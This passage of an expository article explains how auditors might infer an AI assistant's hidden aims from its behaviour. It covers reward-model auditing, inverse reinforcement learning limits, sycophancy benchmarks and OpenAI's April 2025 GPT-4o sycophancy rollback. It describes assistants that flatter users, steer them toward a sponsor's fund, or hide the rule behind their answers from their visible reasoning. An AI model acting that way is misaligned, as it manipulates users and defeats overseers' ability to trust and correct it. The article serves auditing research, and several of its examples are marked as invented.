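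In tests of Obj-Disco on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, models trained on the discovered objectives earned more than 90% as much true reward as models trained on the true reward itself. This percentage includes the reward the untuned model would have earned, so it may overstate how much of the reward the objectives explain.

The most relevant experiment used a public reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. In one run, Obj-Disco gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear advice, 0.27 to length, and 0.08 to "Increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". It found an objective that a language-model judge considered misaligned in 58.8% of 34 runs. Asking a language model to list all the objectives at once never found one. Choosing objectives from a fixed list of 15 candidates found one in 44.1% of runs, which was not significantly worse than Obj-Disco. An auditor would benefit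 from running Obj-Disco several times, since a single run misses the problem about 41% of the time and three independent runs would all miss it about 7% of the time.

Participants found it hard to connect the objectives with behaviour. When they saw examples that Obj-Disco had chosen to illustrate an objective, they picked the right description from four options 40% of the time, compared with 25.5% when the examples were random.

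Applied to another public reward model, Obj-Disco returned the objective "incorporate empathetic validation and normalization of feelings", with a weight of 0.44. An auditor worried about manipulation would want to know this, but the objective only describes a tactic. The tactic could have scored well because it comforts people, gets good ratings or keeps people talking.

### From a rewarded text to a changed mind

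All of these systems produce a function that assigns a number to a text, sometimes taking its prompt into account. The target of a manipulative output is a belief or action in the reader, which is not part of the text. Tests so far have mostly covered properties like toxicity and length, which anyone can judge from the response.

If the reward depended on how readers reacted, the two are related by

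R(x, y) = Σₘ P(m | x, y) U(m)

where m is a state that the reader might be in after reading the response, P(m | x, y) is the probability that the response leaves them in that state, and U(m) is how much the reward valued it. IRL estimates the left-hand side. The target is in U, and getting to it requires P(m | x, y), which is a model of the reader.

Suppose an auditor has such a model for the user who likes fund A. We add a third answer, rare enough that the earlier percentages hardly change. All figures are invented.

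| Answer | User is pleased | User stays in A |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 50% | 50% |
| Flatters the user, recommends A | 90% | 90% |
| Flatters the user, recommends B | 70% | 30% |

Suppose the reward is *a* if the user is pleased, plus *s* if they stay in A. Flattery that recommends A raises the probability of each outcome by 40 percentage points, so 0.4a + 0.4s = 1.8β, and a + s = 4.5β. This equation is consistent with a reward purely for approval, a reward purely for the sale, or any mixture of the two.

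The third answer separates them, because it pleases the user but loses the sale. Its reward differs from the plain answer's by 0.2a − 0.2s. If the log ratios show it scored 0.9β more than the plain answer, then a = 4.5β and s = 0, so the reward was all for approval. If it scored 0.9β less, the reward was all for the sale. An auditor needs answers in which the suspected effects vary separately, and needs a model of the reader to identify them.

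The conclusion depends on that model being accurate. Suppose the third answer actually pleases only 50% of users, because people who like A don't enjoy hearing about B however nicely the assistant puts it. If the reward was purely for approval, this answer would score the same as the plain one. The auditor, still believing the 70% figure, would wrongly conclude that a = s and that half of the reward was for the sale. The predictions of belief change that Shen and colleagues tested were far from accurate, so errors of this size seem likely.

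The auditor also has to decide whose reactions to model. If the reward came from ratings during training, the relevant readers are the people who gave those ratings or, in Williams and colleagues' study, the simulated users. These raters may react quite differently from the people who later use the assistant. If the auditor is trying to identify the model's own goal, the relevant reaction is the one the model predicts, and that prediction may be wrong.

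Targets that take several messages to reach are also harder to infer. If a compliment in the first message makes a sale in the tenth more likely, training will make the compliment more common even if only the sale earns a reward. An auditor who saw only the first message would conclude that the reward was for compliments. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) describes a version of this problem within a single response, for models tuned on example answers. The log-probability of each token is its reward plus the change in a *value function*, which estimates the reward still to come. Over a whole response these changes cancel except at the two ends, so the total reward is easier to recover than any single token's reward.

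In a conversation, the user's unpredictable replies come between the model's messages. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* identifies the handling of such chance events as one of the main theoretical weaknesses of maximum-entropy IRL, which a later version of the method addresses. Bou and colleagues avoid the issue by treating each prompt and response as a complete episode, so they could not detect a sales pitch that builds over ten messages.

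*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) points out that inferring what someone wants from what they say, as people do all the time, can be seen as a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). For example, someone who hears a friend praise a terrible cake uses what they know about how praise makes people feel to infer whether the friend liked the cake or was being kind.

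## When several aims explain the same behaviour

When fund A is the best choice for the user, an observer can't tell from the fund assistant's recommendation whether it serves the user or A's managers, because either aim would lead it to recommend A. Similarly, a friend might praise an excellent cake out of honesty or kindness, so the praise reveals less about the friend than praise for a terrible cake would.

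For two candidate aims, Bayes' rule takes a simple form. The observer starts with the prior odds and multiplies them by one likelihood ratio per answer:

odds of sponsor to user after n answers = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

where rᵢ = P(answer i | sponsor, context i) / P(answer i | user, context i)

Suppose the observer records only which fund the assistant recommends, and that an assistant would recommend A to this user 95% of the time with or without a sponsor. Each recommendation of A then multiplies the odds of a sponsor by 0.95/0.95, and each recommendation of B multiplies them by 0.05/0.05. Both ratios equal 1, so an observer who starts with a 20% suspicion of a sponsor will still have a 20% suspicion after a thousand recommendations.

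### Contexts where the aims diverge

Now suppose a retired user asks the same question, and B is clearly better for them. Suppose also, again with invented figures, that an assistant serving the user recommends A to such people 5% of the time, and one serving the sponsor does so 80% of the time. A single recommendation of A then multiplies the odds that the assistant serves the sponsor by 16, raising the probability from 20% to 80%. Promoting a payday lender to someone in financial distress was such strong evidence of a sponsor for the same reason, since an assistant serving the user would rarely do it.

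If only a fraction f of conversations involve someone who should choose B, the average evidence per conversation is f × D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two assistants' recommendations in those conversations. With these figures, D is about 1.9 in natural-log units. Suppose there is a sponsor and the observer wants to raise the odds of one by a factor of 100, which takes 4.6 units. If f is 1%, the observer will need about 240 ordinary conversations on average, or two or three if they can pick users who should choose B.

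Picking them requires knowing which fund is better for whom, and an investigator may know less about funds than the assistant. A cautious sponsor can also shrink f by telling the assistant to push A only when A is a defensible choice. This also reduces the harm to users, but makes the sponsor much harder to detect.

### Rewards that no behaviour can tell apart

Some pairs of aims never diverge. The oldest results of this kind concern an agent that moves between states and always acts optimally. Ng and Russell proved in 2000 exactly which reward functions fit such an agent's policy π. In the version that Amin and Singh (2016) give in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the reward R is a list with one number per state, and it fits if and only if, for every action a,

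(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy π and under action a. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the expected total discounted reward from each state if the agent follows π. The inequality therefore means that the agent never gains by deviating from π for one step.

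If R is equal in every state, the left-hand side is zero, which confirms that such a reward fits any policy. Multiplying R by a positive number α and adding a constant c in every state gives a reward, αR + c, that always fits the same behaviour as R. Amin and Singh regard this last ambiguity as superficial, like the choice between counting in dollars and in cents.

*Potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999, is less superficial. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, with zero for states that end the conversation. Then replace the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a with

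R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each step takes away the potential that the previous step added, so the total changes only by the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. Suppose an assistant earns 10 for a sale and 0 for anything else, with γ = 0.9. It can try to sell at once or use a message to win the user's trust first. Let the potential be 5 when the user trusts the assistant and 0 otherwise.

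| Conversation | Original rewards | Shaped rewards | Discounted total under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells at once | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wins trust, then sells | 0, then 10 | 4.5, then 5 | 9 |
| Wins trust, then fails to sell | 0, then 0 | 4.5, then −5 | 0 |

The shaped and original rewards produce the same behaviour in every possible setting. An auditor who recovered the shaped reward would find 4.5 points for winning trust and might conclude that the assistant valued trust for its own sake, while one who recovered the original reward would conclude that the assistant cared only about sales.

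### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, added a transformation that matters more for manipulation. They let the reward depend on the state that follows an action, which for a chatbot could be the user's state of mind after reading. An agent choosing what to write can't choose the user's reaction, so only the average reward over possible reactions affects its behaviour. Any change that preserves

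E[R(s, a, S′)], averaged over the next state S′

is therefore invisible. Skalse and colleagues call this *S′-redistribution*.

The flattering answer that pleases 90% of users earns an average reward of 0.9 under three different schemes: 1 for a pleased user and 0 for a displeased one, 0.9 for everybody, or 0 for a pleased user and 9 for a displeased one. The last gives the same average even though it rewards displeasing users. The calculation in the previous section could separate approval from the sale only under the assumption that a given reaction earns the same reward whichever answer caused it. If the reward for a reaction can depend on the answer, we can't tell which reaction earns more, even with a perfect model of the reader.

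Skalse and colleagues worked out what various kinds of data leave undetermined even in unlimited supply. These are some of their results for a fixed environment:

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Choices of an optimal agent that uses all its best actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Choices of an agent that makes costly mistakes exponentially less often | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
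| Exact total reward of every complete episode | Shaping with zero potential at the start, and rewards for steps that the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of complete episodes | Shaping with equal potential at every start, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of any two fragments of episodes | Only rewards for steps that can't happen |

An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its reward than a perfect one, because the frequency of a mistake indicates how much reward the agent loses by making it. Working this out requires knowing how noisy the agent is, but an outside auditor usually doesn't know this parameter, β. Comparisons of fragments come closest to determining the reward, but they have to be made according to the hidden reward itself. A developer might get them by querying the reward model used in training. An outsider who sees only the assistant's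 behaviour is limited to the first two rows.

The remaining ambiguity is harmless if the only purpose is to train another agent to act well in the same environment, but it becomes serious when the environment changes. Suppose the assistant meets sceptical users, and flattery pleases only 30% of them. The reward for pleasing users now averages 0.3 for a flattering answer, while the flat reward still averages 0.9. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if actions have different consequences in the new environment than in the old one, then for any average values one chooses for those actions, some reward that fits all the old data will produce them. An auditor who has watched an assistant only with trusting users therefore cannot be sure of its aims with sceptical ones.

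### Choosing what the agent faces

Amin and Singh found that changing the environment can also help, if the observer controls the changes. Their example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y is rewarding too, but less so, and the agent passes through it when that doesn't make the route longer. Both explanations predict the same path in this maze. After the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's route shows that it does value y. In another maze, it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which gives a rough measure of how much it values y relative to x.

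They then asked how fast an experimenter could learn the reward for each of d states if any environment were possible. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Put states in pairs and let the agent either stay in one or move to the other. Its choices show which state in each pair it prefers, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state.
2. Do the same to find the worst state.
3. For every remaining state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α.
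4. Raise α if the agent takes the gamble and lower it if the agent stays, halving the uncertainty each time. The α at which the agent is indifferent gives that state's value on a scale from worst to best.

With d states, the number of environments needed for a precision of ε grows only as log(d/ε), because one environment can test many states at once. For 1,000 states and a precision of 1%, fewer than 30 environments are enough, provided the experimenter sees what the agent would do in every state.

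A real experimenter has less freedom, so Amin and Singh also ran simulations in which they could change a ten-by-ten grid only by building walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. When they chose each maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the largest error in any square's estimated value averaged 0.27 after 25 mazes. With randomly chosen mazes it was at best 0.97, almost the full value of a square worth 1. The best result from a single maze was above 5.

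An auditor could adapt this to the fund assistant by inventing users for whom A is worse by varying amounts. If B charges lower fees, the auditor could test how large the difference must be before the assistant recommends B. Repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 2 percentage points would locate the switching point to within 0.01 points in eight questions, or more if the answers are noisy. An assistant that puts the user first should switch near zero, other things being equal. One that switches at 0.5 points seems to value selling A as much as saving the user 0.5% of their investment each year.

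The procedure can't distinguish R from αR + c, and it can't rule out an agent that is indifferent to everything. It also assumes that the agent acts optimally for a reward that is attached to states and stays the same in every environment. The switching point might also be explained by the assistant honestly believing that A's managers are good enough to earn back half a point in fees.

### Wrong beliefs look like hidden aims

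When an assistant decides what to recommend, the value it places on an answer y is Σₘ P(m | y) U(m). This is the same sum as in the previous section, except that P is now the assistant's own belief about the outcomes m, and U is how much the assistant values them. Only the product of P and U affects the choice. If an observer attributes a different belief P′ to the assistant, under which every outcome is still possible, the observer can get exactly the same choices by replacing U(m) with U(m) × P(m | y) / P′(m | y), so an error about the assistant's beliefs becomes an error about its aims.

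Suppose an honest assistant expects A to return one percentage point more than B, while a sponsored one expects A to return one point less but values the sale as much as two points of return. Both prefer A by one point, so they will recommend it equally often. To tell them apart, the auditor could supply strong evidence that A will return one point less. The honest assistant should then prefer B, while the sponsored one, which already believed this, will keep recommending A. But if the honest assistant distrusts the evidence, it will also keep recommending A and look sponsored.

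The auditor may not be able to learn the assistant's beliefs from its written reasoning. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's visible reasoning can show no trace of a hidden rule that decides its answer.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses how much a wrong assumption about an agent distorts the reward inferred from its behaviour. The standard methods tolerate some kinds of wrong assumption, but even a slightly wrong discount factor, or slightly wrong probabilities for each action's outcomes, can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

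A small error in the discount factor can grow over the course of a sales conversation. The compliment in the previous section makes a sale nine messages later more likely. If the assistant's discount factor is 0.9, a reward nine steps away counts for 0.9⁹, or about 39% of its value. An auditor who assumes 0.8 will calculate 13%. To explain the same compliment, the auditor must suppose that the sale is worth 2.9 times its real value, relative to any immediate reward.

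Discounting may not even take this form. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies agents that discount as people seem to, weighting a reward t steps away by, for example, 1/(1 + t). In one example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefits have a reward of 30. Beforehand, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. An observer who assumes consistent preferences might infer that this person enjoys owning gym memberships. Skalse and Abate proved that an observer generally can't learn enough about the reward from such an agent's behaviour to identify the policy that would be best for the agent. It is unclear which form of discounting, if any, describes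 a language model trained on ratings of single replies.

### Simplicity and the agent's errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that when several aims explain the same behaviour, an observer can't identify the right one by choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do. They describe an agent by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all the agent's skills and biases. An observer sees at most the policy π = p(R) and wants to recover R.

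Without assumptions about the planner, the process that turns a reward into behaviour, any reward is consistent with any policy, because some planner would produce that policy from that reward. If the fund assistant recommends A to people who should buy B, it may be optimized to sell A, or it may be optimized to help them but be bad at comparing funds. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation. Amin and Singh's guarantee avoids this problem only by assuming a perfect planner.

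To apply Occam's razor, Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. No pair can be much simpler than the policy, because a short program can run the planner on the reward and obtain π. But three absurd pairs are almost as simple as that:

- The planner carries out π regardless of the reward, and the reward is zero.
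- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes whichever action has the *lowest* immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

Armstrong later said in a talk that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", meaning every decision they make is the best one possible.

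The true pair, planner p and reward R, also has a mirror image, −p and −R, where −p is the planner that treats any reward as p would treat its negative. Both pairs produce the same policy, and describing the mirror image takes only two extra minus signs. Behaviour and simplicity therefore cannot distinguish an assistant that skilfully helps the user from one that wants to harm the user and always picks the worst way to do it. The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains that two theories that make identical predictions keep the same relative probability whatever data arrive.

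Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair a reasonable person would endorse is more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of human bias has to explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and thousands of years of study have not produced a simple theory. These arguments are qualitative, and Armstrong and Mindermann call their conclusion a conjecture.

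This is the weakest step in the argument. If a planner and a reward do generate the behaviour, the shortest program for the policy might work by computing that pair and running it. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one, however complicated the true one is. The argument may also prove too much, since a physicist could "explain" the universe with a law that lists everything that happens, and few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics. But a physicist who only wants predictions can use any split between laws and starting conditions that gives the right ones, while someone investigating an assistant's aims needs to find the correct split between planner and reward.

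Neither reply deals with the mirror image. A program that searches for the smallest number is no longer than one that searches for the largest, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer the helpful assistant to the incompetent saboteur. People rule out the saboteur by assuming that an agent this capable does not fail at its own aims every time. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a *normative assumption*, because no amount of observed behaviour can establish it, and they hope that a few such assumptions plus enough data will be enough to infer an agent's aims. Developers of language models also know that training pushed the model towards higher reward, which makes a planner that always minimises the training reward very implausible. The aim the model itself represents could still differ from that reward.

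### Observers of 36 known characters

In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) of the University of Idaho measured how much observers can in practice infer about an agent from its behaviour. They had the language model Llama 3.1-8B play characters in a text-based dungeon. Each character combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine belief systems from the game Dungeons & Dragons, ranging from "Lawful Good" to "Chaotic Evil". They assigned the 36 profiles themselves, so they knew the right answers. They then trained classifiers on 10,338 games to identify each character's profile from a record of what it met and did.

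The classifiers identified the motivation 98% to 100% of the time, but the best one identified the belief system only 34.0% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. They recovered 1.95 of the 2.00 bits needed to specify a motivation and 0.52 of the 3.17 bits needed to specify a belief system. Starace's doctoral dissertation, *Which Truths to Tell* (2026), reports 49% for belief systems, but the 34.0% comes from a revised analysis in the paper.

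The difference between motivations and beliefs fits the argument about diverging contexts. A character who wants wealth collects treasure, and one who wants speed takes as few actions as possible, so their behaviour differs throughout the game. But characters with different moral outlooks often do the same thing. A character who helps a stranger may be kind, expect a favour in return, or be recruiting an ally. The classifiers did best on Chaotic Evil characters, at 59.4%, and tended to label ambiguous characters "True Neutral".

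Starace and Soule redesigned the dungeon to create more contexts where the belief systems would diverge, increasing the share of squares filled by encounters meant to test values from 30% to 81%. This barely helped the older type of neural network they used at that stage.

One reason may be that the characters did not always act on their assigned beliefs. In one encounter, a prison warden offered a Chaotic Evil character power over helpless prisoners. The character reported the abuse to the authorities because the prisoners' sobs sounded urgent. The scoring system still rated this highly consistent with the character's profile. Starace and Soule suspect that Llama's safety training caused such departures from the assigned beliefs. If so, the 34.0% partly reflects how weakly the words "Chaotic Evil" influenced the model, and not only how hard its beliefs were to read. Better classifiers might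 also recover more of those beliefs. But these classifiers learned from thousands of labelled games, which nobody has for a deployed assistant, and they did worse on characters played by other language models.

The dissertation also reports 2,880 games in which an adversary inferred a character's profile and tried to mislead the character. The share of characters that performed well fell from 71.6% to 57.8%. Of the successful deceptions, 88.5% used true statements with a misleading emphasis, and 10.5% involved made-up claims. An honest helper could have made many of the same true statements, so checking them one at a time would reveal little about the adversary's aim.

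### Why a prompt is easier to identify than an aim

These limits rest on different assumptions from the proof by Hu and colleagues that unlimited data singles out one system prompt, so the two need not conflict.

Hu and colleagues' searcher has the model and can calculate how it would respond to any candidate prompt, so in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the planner is known. The searcher also works with the probability of every token, while an observer of the fund assistant may record only the name of the recommended fund. That record omits useful evidence, because even when A is the better choice, the instructions "help the user" and "sell fund A" would almost certainly produce slightly different probabilities for the wording around the recommendation. If the observer keeps the full text and can run the model under both instructions, the likelihood ratio differs a little from 1, and a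 thousand answers might then be enough to tell the instructions apart.

The searcher is also looking for a text, and the proof guarantees that two different texts give different output probabilities. Different rewards, however, can have the same best policy, since adding one point to the reward for every answer would leave the best policy unchanged.

A recovered prompt also doesn't fully settle what the output was optimized to achieve. The instruction "recommend fund A" could come from a company that takes a commission from A's managers, or from one that has compared the two funds and thinks A is better for its customers.

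## Telling apart the aims behind a sycophantic answer

When an assistant agrees too readily with its user, an investigator may have no underlying instruction to recover. Suppose a user says that fund A is better than fund B, and the assistant praises A more strongly than it would have without hearing that opinion. The model may have taken the user's opinion as evidence about the funds. Training may have shaped the answer to win the user's approval, or to keep the user coming back, the goal Srivastav and colleagues assign to answers that mirror a user's beliefs. Or somebody, such as A's managers, may want the user to think A is better, as the user already does.

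These explanations make different predictions about the assistant's verdict if something about the user changes while the facts about the funds stay the same:

| Explanation | User now prefers B | User turns out to be a fund analyst | User is upset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion taken as evidence | Moves somewhat toward B | Moves further toward the user's view | No change |
| Approval | Moves toward B | Little change, or less agreement if experts punish mistakes | More agreement, if upset people take contradiction badly |
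| Continued use | Moves toward B | Little change | More agreement, and more attempts to keep talking |
| Somebody wants the belief | Still favours A | Still favours A, with more careful arguments | Still favours A, perhaps using the mood as leverage |

The table's entries are deduced rather than measured. Changing the user's preference is the simplest test, and it usually exposes an assistant that is promoting A. The test would fail if the principal were a platform that loses money whenever a customer switches funds, because that platform would want every user to keep their current beliefs.

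Approval and continued use are the hardest two aims to tell apart, but they should produce different replies when the user says goodnight. An assistant optimized for approval would say goodnight back, while one optimized for continued use might ask another question.

### How much agreement does Bayes' rule allow?

A user's opinion is often worth something, so some movement toward it is reasonable. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

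odds that A is better, after hearing the user = odds before × P(user praises A | A is better) / P(user praises A | B is better)

Suppose the assistant initially estimates a 40% chance that A is better (odds of 0.67), and that ordinary users would praise A 60% of the time if it were better and 50% of the time if it were worse. The user's praise should then raise the odds by a factor of 1.2 to 0.8, or a probability of 44%. If the assistant instead says 70%, its log-odds have risen by 1.25. The user's praise justifies only 0.18 of that rise, and the remaining 1.07 is sycophantic.

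Now suppose the user is an analyst who would praise A 80% of the time if it were better and 30% if it were worse. The assistant should then put the probability that A is better at 64%, so an answer of 70% is only slightly too agreeable. An answer that is sycophantic to one user can therefore be nearly reasonable to another.

In practice, nobody knows how informative a given user's opinion is. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) controls for this by asking models for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with an opinion from a named third party, then with the same opinion from the user. If the assistant in the example gives 40% with no opinion, 50% when "Emma" prefers A and 70% when the user does, the log-odds rise by 0.41 whoever holds the view and by a further 0.85 when the user holds it.

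The team tested this on uncertain judgements about how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral and whether it is culturally acceptable. The average shifts in log-odds were as follows.

| Model | Third party holds the view | Further shift if the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
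| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A further shift of 1.16 would turn 50% into 76%, and one of 0.08 would turn it into 52%. GPT-4o-mini moved a fair amount toward the stated opinion, mostly regardless of whose it was. The smallest Llama model moved toward the user's opinion but not the third party's. The sizes are not robust, though. When the researchers sampled five answers per question instead of one, that Llama model's further shift fell to 0.35.

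The control can also leave the estimate of sycophancy too high or too low. A user may know more about their own situation than a stranger called Emma does, in which case some of the extra shift is reasonable. But mentioning only Emma's view hints that the user shares it, as Atwell and colleagues acknowledge, so the subtraction may remove some sycophancy too.

Their other measure tests whether agreement makes a model less rational. The researchers elicit the model's prior and its likelihoods for a piece of evidence, compute the posterior that Bayes' rule requires, and compare it with the model's stated posterior. Agreement increased the error when the model's estimate was already too high, and mostly reduced it when the estimate was too low. This pattern follows almost from arithmetic alone, since raising an estimate that is already too high must make it worse. The correct value is also calculated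 without the user's opinion, so this measure treats even a justified response to that opinion as a departure from Bayes' rule.

Another way around the problem is to ask about claims on which a user's opinion should carry almost no weight. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) uses 349 claims about which users are unlikely to know anything that a model doesn't, such as whether daily social media use makes teenagers substantially more anxious. Language models wrote 32 prompts per claim, ranging from sceptical to credulous, and the researchers discarded any that contained new evidence. The same language models then estimated how strongly each prompt and each reply supported the claim. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's log-odds on the prompt's log-odds.

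In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored about zero and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 28, the highest of the current flagship models. A score of 28 means that when a user goes from sounding 20% sure to sounding 80% sure, a reply that expressed 40% confidence would express about 59%. The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact scores, because they differed by 8 to 22 points depending on which of two language models wrote the prompts.

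All the models deferred more when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted than when the user discussed the claim. On those tasks, the flagship models scored between 17 and 70, and Fable 5 scored 19. None of the four explanations obviously predicts this increase. It looks more like a habit of carrying out instructions without disputing their premises.

### Does it matter who sees the answer?

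If a model agrees in order to please the user, it has no reason to agree when the user will never see the answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5, and Claude Sonnet 5. To multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, they added a sentence in which the user endorsed a wrong option. In one condition, the model was led to expect that the user would read its answer and perhaps respond. In the other, it was led to expect that only a private grader would see the answer. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. The models had understood the difference, since they could use it in a points game where the best move depended on who was reading.

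Other results fit the evidence explanation. The models adopted the wrong option far more often when a credible source endorsed it than when the user did, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. When the user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's option. However, an unsupported claim from the user had more influence than the same claim from the user's friend, which is hard to justify as a response to evidence.

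The audience test is weaker evidence against approval as the aim than it looks. In both conditions, the researchers told the model that only factual correctness would affect its score, which may have suppressed any attempt to please. More importantly, training that rewarded agreement could produce a habit of agreeing that persists without an audience. The result counts against the idea that these models represent the user's approval as an aim and act on it, but it doesn't help much in determining whether training rewarded approval.

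How a model comes to agree less also matters. On a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. But Opus 5 also adopted only 27% of suggestions from credible sources, compared with Sonnet 5's 98%. Some of Opus 5's apparent independence may therefore be a general tendency to reject suggestions. Shapira and colleagues found a similar link inside two small open models. When they set to zero 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported agreement with users, the models became less sycophantic but also less likely to accept correct answers from reliable sources.

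These findings concern factual questions. The researchers found no consistent sign that the same mechanism produces excessive praise for a user's work or excessive validation of their personal judgements and moral views.

### Being kind and wanting to look kind

Praise is where approval seems the most natural explanation, and cognitive scientists already had a model of it. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, studied how people respond when an honest answer might hurt, and explained their choices by three goals: being informative, being kind and making a good impression. In 2025, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* applied the model to AI systems. A speaker who thinks a cake deserves s stars chooses the remark u with probability

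P(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [ω_inf U_inf(u, s) + ω_soc U_soc(u) + ω_pre U_pre(u)])

The three utilities depend on what a listener would conclude from the remark:

- U_inf is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the speaker's real opinion.
- U_soc is the number of stars that the listener will, on average, think the speaker gave.
- U_pre is the logarithm of the probability that the listener thinks the speaker balances honesty and kindness in a proportion φ. A speaker with φ = 1 wants to look purely honest, and one with φ = 0 wants to look purely kind.

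The weights ω say how much each goal matters, and α says how consistently the speaker picks the best remark.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how choices reveal the weights. Take a one-star cake, leave out U_pre and set α to 1. Suppose that "terrible" gives the listener an 80% chance of inferring one star and an average guess of 1.2 stars. For "not amazing" the figures are 30% and 2.2 stars, and for "good" they are 2% and 4 stars. If the weights on information and kindness add up to one, the model predicts these choices:

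| Weight on information | "Terrible" | "Not amazing" | "Good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 61% | 34% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 38% | 24% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 25% | 61% |

A speaker who said "terrible" 60 times in 100, "not amazing" 35 times and "good" 5 times would have a weight on information of about 0.8. In the full procedure, which works the same way, the researchers had language models choose among eight remarks about cakes, poems and presentations rated from one to five stars. They counted the choices and computed which values of the weights, φ, and α made those counts probable. They also asked each model what the remarks literally mean, because the listener's conclusions depend on those meanings.

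In commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, a small amount of reasoning before the answer raised φ by about 0.23, toward looking honest, and more reasoning had no further effect. The same team also followed Qwen and Llama models through training on preference data, and found that the weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Both models ended with a higher weight on information when the data emphasised truthfulness and following instructions than when it emphasised harmlessness. But Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama whichever data they received, and the starting model appeared to matter more than the feedback. An auditor who inferred the training signal from the final weights could easily be measuring the starting model instead.

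The researchers proposed that sycophancy can be recognized by a low φ and a high weight on presentation, with low weights on both information and actual kindness. A speaker with this pattern wants to look kind more than to be kind, which is close to the approval explanation. The researchers found the pattern in all three companies' models when the prompt described an assistant that wants to make someone feel good.

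This result should make us doubt the labels. The prompt asked the models to make people feel good, yet the fit assigned a low weight to that goal and a high weight to appearing kind. Perhaps the models only acted as if they had the goal in the prompt. Or the fit may not reliably separate the two goals, and the paper warns that inference may not be robust in a model this complex. The team has not yet tested the signature on models trained to be sycophantic.

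The fit also assumes that the speaker has only these three goals, that each extra star pleases the listener equally, and that the speaker picks from a fixed menu. Keeping the listener talking is not one of those goals, so the fit would still assign a model with that aim some mixture of honesty, kindness and presentation. Attempts to extend the method to free text had problems, partly because smaller models didn't produce alternatives covering the full range of opinions.

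### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company also described how it trained the model, so readers can compare the aims its outputs suggested with the behavior that training rewarded.

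The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. If this explanation is right, the replies were optimized for approval.

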